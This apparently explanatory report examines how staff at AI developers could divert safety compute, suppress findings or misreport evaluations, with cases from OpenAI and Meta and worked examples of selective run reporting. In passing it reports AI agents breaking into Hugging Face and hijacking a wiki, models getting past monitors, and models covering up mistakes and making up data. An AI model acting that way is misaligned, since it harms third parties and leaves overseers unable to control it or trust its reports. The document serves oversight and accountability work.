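# Insider incentives to divert or conceal safety work at AI developers

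## The conduct, the people and their duties

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also do most of the work of finding out whether those models are dangerous. Their staff test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or automate an attack on a computer network, monitor how it behaves in use, and report their findings to executives, regulators and the public. This is safety work, meaning research, testing, monitoring and reporting intended to find or reduce a model's dangers. It takes staff, money and computing time that the company could otherwise use to improve or sell the model, and a bad result can delay a launch.

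An insider is anyone whose job gives access to safety work, from a junior researcher to the chief executive. Insiders decide how much of this work gets done, which findings are reported to management and how the results are presented to the public, and some of them gain when the news is good. Outsiders have few other sources of information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out that details about AI and its risks have come primarily from the companies developing it.

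Much safety work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The results can change what a developer may do with its most valuable product, because the developer's published rules, called its safety framework, specify which results require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that further tests had shown Astra to be the company's first model over the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

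### Diversion, suppression and misreporting

Diversion means taking staff, money or compute (time on the specialised chips that train and run models) promised to safety work and using it for something else. In a hypothetical case, a company tells the public that a team studying deceptive models will get a tenth of its chips for a year. In the third month, the head of infrastructure gives most of those chips to a product team and leaves the internal dashboard showing the old allocation.

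Suppression means keeping a safety finding from people entitled to it. For example, a tester at the same imaginary company finds that a new model gives usable help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Company rules require every such finding to go to a review committee. Her manager removes the finding from the committee's papers and tells her they will come back to it after launch.

Misreporting means giving a false or misleading account of what an evaluation did or found. For example, a team might spend one afternoon on a hacking test, with most of the model's tools switched off, and then write that specialists made a thorough attempt to get the model to break in and that it failed. It is true that the model failed, but calling the attempt thorough is misleading.

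Diversion, misreporting and suppression can occur together. A team that has lost its chips runs less thorough tests, and whoever writes them up is then tempted to overstate how thorough they were. But each leaves different evidence. Diversion shows up in allocation records, if anyone compares them with what was promised. Misreporting leaves a document that a checker can compare with the test logs. Suppression may leave only a gap in the record, so a checker has to suspect that a finding existed before looking for it.

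### The path of a safety result

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their procedures for a reader to follow a result from budget to publication. OpenAI's steps may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for resourcing its safety framework. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the policy is carried out, including whether it gets enough resources. Safety work can require a lot of resources. Constantin said that one new OpenAI monitoring system, which samples every token (a word or piece of a word), uses roughly 20 per cent extra compute. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes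 with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The people who allot resources know both what the company promised and what the safety team got. The team knows what it got but perhaps not what an executive said in public or to a regulator, and outsiders know at most what was promised.

Testers then design and run the test. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out a model's full ability, and it is hard to tell from a low score alone whether they made a serious attempt. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its automated tests have indicative thresholds, score levels that the company sets in advance as a sign of danger. Slower "deep dives",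 such as expert attack exercises or wet-lab studies, check what the automated tests suggest. Unless the tester writes it down, nobody later in the process will know which settings she tried, which she skipped for lack of time and which odd runs she set aside.

Information can next be lost in the write-up. At OpenAI, the scores go into a Capabilities Report together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results", and whoever compiles the report has to judge what is noteworthy. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a broad assessment called a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. At both companies, most readers have not seen the raw record that the drafters have seen.

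Reviewers then read the report. At OpenAI, they are a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer investigation. Anthropic asks its staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, for comments on weak methods and missing evidence. Reviewers may know more than the testers about how other models scored or what safeguards are available, but they know about this particular test only from the documents they are given and the answers to the questions they think to ask.

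At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, and can accept leftover risk and act without the advisory group. A committee of the board can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal compliance, adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report, then pass it with the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The decision-makers know things the testers may never hear, such as the launch date a customer is counting on or what a rival is about to ship. The board depends on what executives bring it and what it thinks to ask for.

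A safety finding may also matter to decisions made well before the public can use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and external release.

The last step is the system card, the report on a model's tests and risks that a developer publishes with the model. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses, to protect intellectual property or safety. Results pass through many stages of selection before they reach a system card, so its readers can't tell whether a model tested well or unfavourable results were edited out. Many employees can, since OpenAI lets staff request, within limits, a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and Anthropic has committed to showing its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees.

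### Deceiving the employer and concealing for it

In hand-offs like these, economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent knows more about how the task was done. The tester is her manager's agent, the manager is the chief executive's, and the chief executive is the board's. The company is also, in a sense, an agent of regulators and the public, who leave most of the testing to it and rely on its account.

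That makes two kinds of case. In one, an employee deceives the employer, as when the head of infrastructure hides the missing chips from the chief executive, or a tester makes up a test run she had no time to do. The company is the victim and wants to know the truth. It can check the logs and budget records, require a second signature, and dismiss people.

In the other, an employee or executive conceals on the employer's behalf. Suppose the chief executive tells the safety team to leave a finding out of a report to a regulator, and the team complies. Nobody in the chain of command is deceived, but the regulator is, and it owns none of the instruments.

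A control that stops a rogue employee can fail when company leaders order the misconduct, because they also oversee the control. Requiring a colleague's countersignature makes it harder for a tester to pass off an invented run, but if leaders ordered a finding omitted, the countersigner works for them. The logs still exist, but the company decides who reads them. An internal reporting line may lead to the executive involved, and an employee who refuses the order risks being fired. Some controls could make concealment by leaders easier. Tight limits on who can see test data hinder a rogue employee, but they also reduce the number of people who could contradict the published account.

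OpenAI's advisory group is well placed to catch a team that oversells its results, but much less well placed to check the leadership, which appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can proceed without them. The board is meant to check the leadership, but under the framework it gets its information largely from that same leadership. Some of Anthropic's provisions seem aimed at this problem. A staff complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one board member, and outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. However, Anthropic requires outside review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. Otherwise, review happens when the trust asks for it or the company chooses it.

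One such review is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). To write it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public still did not see the material, but an outside organization told them that some was missing.

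Real cases may not fit neatly into one category. A product manager who hides a bad result from the chief executive because he believes the launch will save the company deceives his employer while thinking he is serving it. An executive may also let staff know that she would rather not hear certain things, so that they withhold them without being ordered to. In both cases, it helps to ask who lacked the information and whether that party controls the check that should have supplied it.

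### Telling misconduct from disagreement, error and secrecy

A company can cut a safety budget, miss a danger or redact half a page without anyone having done wrong. Whether someone did wrong usually depends on whether they had a duty to disclose the information or spend the resources on safety, whether they knew of that duty, and whether their conduct misled anyone.

A duty can come from company policy, a public commitment, the law or a contract, such as an employment agreement or the terms on which an outside evaluator gets access. One document may contain more than one kind of duty. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and kept the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's policy describes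 the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one breaks no promise. But the policy also commits the company to report the goals it fails to meet, so hiding a miss would be a breach.

The difference between misconduct and error is what the person knew. Monitoring was not running on the OpenAI model that broke into the software company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company having underestimated the model. If that is right, it was a bad misjudgement but not dishonest. An engineer who reassigns chips on a manager's instruction, without knowing that the company had promised them to someone else, is in a similar position. The manager may have known about the promise, which could make the instruction misconduct.

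Asking who was misled distinguishes open reprioritisation from concealment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A company that openly moved 100 people off safety projects might deserve harsh criticism and might be breaking a commitment, but it would not be concealing anything, and the people who relied on the commitment could respond. Dated public records help them do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, archives each former goal with the date the company set it and the reason it was removed.

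Honest disagreement is not suppression either. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They judged the threshold differently on much the same evidence, and both published their views. An employee who loses a similar argument inside a company has not witnessed suppression for that reason alone. It would be suppression if someone then removed her dissent from papers that the rules require the board to see.

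Legitimate secrecy is hard to tell from concealment, because a person hiding bad news would give the same reasons for it. Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting a Risk Report, and each can be a good one. A report that spelled out how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous, for example. After METR's review appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions, according to ETV Bharat, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Readers can check whether the company admits that something is missing, and whether anyone independent has seen it and judged whether it matters. Anthropic undertakes to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version.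 Its redaction rules can change, however, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists redaction scope and transparency among the changes to the policy since the previous report.

The missing chips are a clear case because the company had made a promise, the head of infrastructure knew about it, and the dashboard was false. If the tenth had been only one option in an internal planning memo, there would have been no duty. If he had not known about the promise, he would have made a mistake that somebody else should have prevented. If he had announced the change, the company would have broken its promise openly.

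Many duties are less precise than a duty to provide a tenth of the chips. "Sufficient" resources and "noteworthy" observations leave room for judgement, and a person under pressure can gradually stretch these terms without writing anything false. The third question matters most in those cases, and it is best asked about the readers: what did the board, the regulator or the public come to believe about the test, and would they still have believed it after spending an hour with the logs?

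## Documented cases of diverted resources and withheld findings

OpenAI once promised a large share of its compute to safety research, but people who worked with the team meant to receive it say the team never got anything close to that share. The evidence for this and the other known disputes varies widely in quality. A case is classed as "admitted" if the company accepts the central fact, and "documented" if outsiders have seen records that establish it. All other cases are allegations, which carry more weight when the people making them give their names.

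### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

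The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its members, about 25 people. As he left, Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave a fuller account, based on half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. They also said the team's budget never came near 20 per cent and that leaders routinely refused its flex requests. By their account, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn.

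His sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman then won his job back. One said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If the five are right, the team may have gone short largely because Sutskever, its advocate, had lost his influence. The other account suggests that the company never arranged to deliver what it had announced.

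A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026 reported the size of the shortfall, in passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to the magazine, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

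On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep its promise of 20 per cent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Because the senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could say yes without giving one. The company also told them that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, rather than one team.

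The 2023 announcement supports part of that answer. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its main bet in basic research and said it expected many teams to contribute, so the team had no clear claim to the whole 20 per cent. But OpenAI tied the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If OpenAI now counts that work towards the 20 per cent, it has widened its original promise.

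### What a checkable promise has to specify

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, making the promised fifth 20 units. When the company's total reaches 500 units, those 20 units are 4 per cent of it, but providing them still fulfils the promise. Someone who understood the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would expect 100 units. Many people did understand it that way. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, the senators' letter omitted the words "to date", and in 2026 Tech Brew still described the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power.

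The timing is just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it could expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows how much these readings differ for an imaginary company whose July 2023 chips can do 100 units of work a year and whose total capacity doubles annually.

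| Reading of the promise | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all the company's compute, each year | 20 | 160 | 300 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, each year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's July 2023 compute, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, nearly all in the last year | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading of the promise gives safety research fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. Under the least generous reading, a team with 1 per cent of the compute in its first year is exactly on schedule, so the New Yorker's figure alone doesn't prove a breach. No one can declare the literal promise broken before July 2027, when the four years end. If Murati made the remark attributed to her, it would be more damaging, because it would mean that a senior executive thought the company could not keep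 a promise it was still making in public.

The wording of the promise is documented, but the shortfall is an allegation, made mostly by unnamed people and partly supported by Leike under his own name. They describe a management decision, and nobody claims that someone took the chips without the leadership's knowledge. The team knew its requests had failed because McGrew told it so, and the people left with the wrong impression were outside the company.

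To let outsiders check a promise like this, a company would have to specify the base, either compute held on a given date or a running total. It would also need a measure, since a simple chip count gives the oldest and newest clusters equal weight, and a period with amounts due along the way, so that it couldn't postpone the work until the final year. Eligible uses are harder to define. Under the 2023 wording, research on controlling superhuman systems qualifies and a filter that stops ChatGPT from producing hate speech does not, but a lot of safety work lies between the two. The promise would also have to define who counts as safety staff. A company could report a product engineer who spends one day a week on safety as a whole safety employee, a fifth of one, or none.

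OpenAI could have promised the Superalignment team 5 per cent of the annual computing capacity of its July 2023 chips in each of the four years. An auditor with the usage logs could then have determined after one year whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, and disbanding the team would not have made the answer less clear.

More recent figures don't meet this standard either. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same percentage as the 2023 promise, and the two are easy to confuse. The 20 per cent is an addition to the inference (the running of models) that the system monitors, and it varies a lot with the workload. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not giving a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. If the monitored inference made up a tenth of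 a company's computing, the monitoring would add only 2 per cent to the total.

Staff numbers have similar gaps. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one unnamed person in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). That is a large move if it happened, but protecting the company's systems overlaps only partly with testing models for danger, and the total number of production engineers is not given. Anthropic transferred more than 100 employees to safety projects, but the share of its workforce this represents and how long they will stay are not given.

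### Warnings that executives received and set aside

Some months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman first reported this in The New York Times that September, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. According to the full text, which DT Next republished, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that the company added no security protocols afterwards. They also said that colleagues had raised similar questions for months, some about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that managers dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

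An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for safety concerns. He conceded "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not deny that the emails exist or dispute their contents.

The warnings are documented in emails that the Times reporters read but did not publish. The claim that nothing changed comes only from two people the newspaper did not name. The Times is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it disclosed in the article. The lawsuit is a reason to want a second source, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the emails exist.

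The warning reached people with the authority to act on it, so this was not suppression as defined earlier. They seem to have weighed it against a release date and kept the date, which was a management decision and quite possibly a bad one. The warning complicates Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the Hugging Face tests went unmonitored because the company had underestimated the model. If the emails were about those tests, or about the same gap in monitoring, the executives' own staff had told them otherwise, and the error is harder to excuse. The article doesn't establish whether the emails were about either, or what the board heard, and a board that never learned of the warning could not have overruled the executives.

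Some outsiders made similar complaints on the record. Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron said that OpenAI seemed angry when his team showed it a way into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, said a report about access to users' private chats stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI fixed that flaw. Both accounts describe slow or defensive handling, though the company eventually acted in each case. They make the employees' description of the culture more plausible but don't confirm anything about the tests.

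AsiaOne reports that internal complaints about security at OpenAI began before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five unnamed people said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One worry was that anybody with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, has argued publicly that AI leaders feel they cannot trade speed for security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared code does not include the numerical values that make up its models. Here too, if the five are right, the concerns reached the people in charge, and the employees object to the priority those people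 gave them.

An older case is closer to suppression. According to the New Yorker passages in thezvi, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and Altman did not mention it during many hours of briefing the board. McCauley, a board member, learned of it when an employee stopped her as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the review "just was kind of completely ignored". Hilton is a named witness to the missing review, but the passages contain no direct evidence of why Altman didn't tell the board. He may have concealed the breach, thought it unimportant or forgotten it. Whatever the reason, the board lacked information it needed to oversee him and found out only by chance.

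### Incidents disclosed late

In 2026 developers also had to decide when to tell the public that their models had misbehaved. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes the clearest example of delay, in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards. In early October it announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

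The lack of standards is admitted, but the months of silence over the wiki are only reported, and it's unclear whether they were neglect or concealment. The company had no rule on who must hear about an incident and how soon, so staff could stay silent without deciding to break one. They may have left the matter with a team that had more urgent work, which would be neglect. It would be concealment if someone proposed telling the wiki's operators and an executive refused. Internal messages would probably show which it was. They may yet become public, because California's attorney general has issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

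A company may also disclose an incident late because it didn't know about it. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives tried to distinguish this from deliberate delay when they wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, asking when the company first learned of it, whether that was before or after Hugging Face detected the breach, and when it first made contact. A company that learns of an attack from the victim has a monitoring problem, while one that knew first and waited has withheld a finding from the party with the strongest claim to hear it. OpenAI has had at least some monitoring problems, since DT Next mentions a retrospective review that found cases of unauthorised internet access that no one had noticed at the time.

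Mother Jones, citing Axios, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors and guardrails during internal safety testing. Axios's unnamed sources said that most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. Disclosing every incident is unrealistic, since nobody would read tens of thousands of reports and many are presumably trivial, so company employees choose which ones the public hears about. In September OpenAI disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior", including models that covered up mistakes and made up data, but readers can't tell how it chose those six. The company also said it would report misalignment from then on.

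### Research that stays inside the company

Developers also withhold ordinary safety research, possibly for good reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its author is confident that all three keep some of this work internal but much less sure why.

Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about how freely the company publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, but acknowledged that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. An unnamed former policy researcher said it had become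 much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said in the report that the company had grown wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals, on safety as well as ability. Two unnamed Anthropic researchers described less restrictive practices at their company. One said its policy was to publish safety research even at commercial cost, and both said it doesn't publish everything, partly because writing up results takes time.

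Managers set all of this as policy, and most of it isn't suppression, because the company didn't owe anyone outside the results. Cases are harder to judge when publication would embarrass the company. The essay's example is a safety technique that works but is too expensive to use. Publishing it would prompt questions about why the company's own products lacked it. Staff could truthfully say they were too busy to write the paper, even if that wasn't the reason.

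### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which may be because it behaves worse than other developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, told the Times that poor security and sloppy training were in some sense specific to OpenAI, though he thought other developers were not much better. But OpenAI has also had a public leadership fight and a series of unhappy departures, which make former staff more likely to talk. A company with no leaks may be well run, or it may just be better at keeping people quiet.

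Kahn's half a dozen sources and the New Yorker's four all knew the work of a team of about 25 people, so some may also be the same individuals. Later compilations can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Fortune (2025) covered one of these, "The OpenAI Files", which two watchdog groups assembled from legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts. Such a collection is useful, but it shouldn't count as new confirmation of the press reports it draws on.

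Insiders also have reasons to stay silent. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make others more cautious.

There is also a bias in the other direction. When a manager deals with an employee's concern, there is no story. Reporters hear from people who lost the argument, and some of those people were wrong. Nobody can calculate a rate from a handful of ignored warnings without knowing how many warnings executives received and acted on.

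Whether misconduct comes to light depends most on what kind it is. A broken public promise remains on record, an attack on another company has a victim who may notice it, and when leaders refuse a team its chips, two dozen people know. A tester who invents a result may have no witness, no victim and no public statement to contradict her, and the false result looks like the others in the table. None of the cases above involves a lone employee who falsified safety work, but given how these cases came to light, that is weak evidence about how often it happens.

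Lone insiders exist at these companies. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne. The charging document includes a still from surveillance video. The charge, which no court had yet tested, concerns spying, not safety results. An invented test run would have been harder to detect than a recorder in a room, because someone would have had to suspect the reported result and check the logs.

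## How evaluation results can mislead

A tester can make a dangerous model look safe without inventing any results. Every evaluation requires choices that competent people make differently, and the published score can mislead if several of those choices favor the same conclusion. Honest testers face the same choices, so a reviewer needs a record of what the testers chose, when, and what they already knew.

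### Where judgement enters

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. Developers often have several versions of a model by the end of training, and these may differ in how often they refuse dangerous requests. A version that refuses nearly everything will score close to zero, which is little evidence of what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Measuring ability therefore requires a version that rarely refuses, while testing safeguards requires the version that customers will get. A reviewer can check the tester's choice if the test log and the release record both identify the exact model file and its settings.

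The tester then decides how much effort to put into elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. But a model that can run programs and correct its own mistakes for hours may complete a task that it would fail if it could only answer in text. Nobody can show that they found the best set-up, so a reasonable standard is to match the effort a capable attacker would make and state the known gaps. The reviewer needs to know the tools, instructions and computing budget used for each task, including in set-ups that the tester tried and dropped.

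The number of attempts can greatly change the result. If a model breaks into a test system in 20 per cent of attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten independent tries. The higher figure matters for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the lower one for an attacker who gets a single chance. A tester can honestly report either figure if she explains which attacker she has in mind, and a log of every attempt lets a reviewer calculate the other.

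Scoring rules can also determine whether a model reaches a danger threshold. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and completes 44 of the remaining 80. It scores 44 per cent if refusals count as failures and 55 per cent if the tester leaves them out, so it reaches a threshold of 50 per cent only under the second rule. For a test of ability, leaving refusals out is easier to defend, and repeating those tasks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better still. A reviewer who has the raw answers and the dated scoring instructions can rescore the test.

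The company should set the threshold before testing and write down why that score would signal danger. It may later have a good reason to change the threshold, for example if human experts do much worse on the test than the company had assumed. But raising the threshold from 50 to 55 the day after a model scores 52 will look suspicious whatever the reason, so the record should show the old value, the date of the change and who had seen the score by then.

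Finally, a summary can overstate the result. "The model scored below our threshold", "we found no evidence that the model can do this" and "the model cannot do this" are increasingly strong claims, and people sometimes write the third when they have evidence only for the first. An honest summary puts the uncertainty and the test's known weaknesses next to the conclusion. Reviewers can use earlier drafts to see which caveats were removed and who removed them.

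Descriptions of outside testing can also mislead. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts, but "external experts assessed the model" could describe any of them. OpenAI said in GPT-4's system card that it had given an outside group early access to the model. That group's evaluation team later became METR, which wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that people should not think it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had run informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

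### The lowest of five runs

The tester also chooses which runs to report, which alone can move a model's reported score across a danger threshold. Suppose a model would average 52 per cent on a dangerous-capability test over a very large number of runs, and the danger threshold is 50 per cent. Each run has a standard error of 3 points, so a single result typically lands about 3 points away from 52 by chance and can fall below the threshold.

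A tester independently runs an evaluation five times on a dangerous model whose true score is 52, and each run has a standard error of 3. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of the five results will be on average 1.16 standard errors below the true score, or about 48.5. A tester who reports only the lowest result has not fabricated data, but the reported score will usually be below the threshold.

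| What the tester reports | Average reported score | Chance that it falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The first run only | 52% | 25% |
| The average of all five runs | 52% | 7% |
| The lowest of the five | 48.5% | 77% |
| The highest of the five | 55.5% | 0.1% |

Reporting all five runs removes the bias, because readers can work out the average. Fixing a rule beforehand also removes it, provided that the rule doesn't pick out an extreme. A rule to report the first run gives 52 on average, but leaves a one in four chance of an unlucky miss. Averaging the runs cuts that chance to 7 per cent. Even a rule to report the lowest of the five would do little harm if the company published the rule, since readers could add the 3.5 points back.

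A tester can get a similar result without planning to. If she repeats the test until a score is below 50, she will need about four runs on average. She may then describe the first three as practice and believe it, since early runs often do have faults. A reviewer can catch this if the testing software logs each run when it starts and testers must record why they are discarding a run before they see its score.

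These figures assume that the runs are independent. Five runs on the same tasks share any error that comes from the choice of tasks, so their results will probably differ by less than the table implies. The tester then gains less by picking the lowest result, but averaging the results also removes less of the error.

On capability tests, companies usually have the opposite incentive. A company launching a coding model wants a high score, and it could report 55.5, the highest of five runs. The same model's score could therefore differ by 7 points depending on whether the company wanted to impress customers or reassure a regulator. The incentives are not always this simple, since a company that sells its model to security teams may welcome a high hacking score. But a reviewer can compare how the company ran the two kinds of test. The reviewer should ask the company for an explanation if it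 gave the model good tools and many attempts on the benchmarks in its launch announcement, but only one attempt without tools on the danger test.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

The best evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public capability leaderboard run by LMArena. Users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to rate each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

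When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that Maverick offered an excellent ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). The claim combined the cost of the model people could download with the score of a different version. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard, and many users assumed it was the public release.

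LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that they showed the experimental model giving long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison also posted, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena then ranked the ordinary Maverick, which came in below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

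Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. According to Neowin, an executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. Meta also had a technical defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers had no indication there that the freely available model would perform differently.

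In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter about the episode, telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was a senior insider speaking under his own name, so his account is stronger evidence than most of those in the previous section. But he was also leaving to found his own company and, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, criticised much else at Meta.

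### How much does private testing help?

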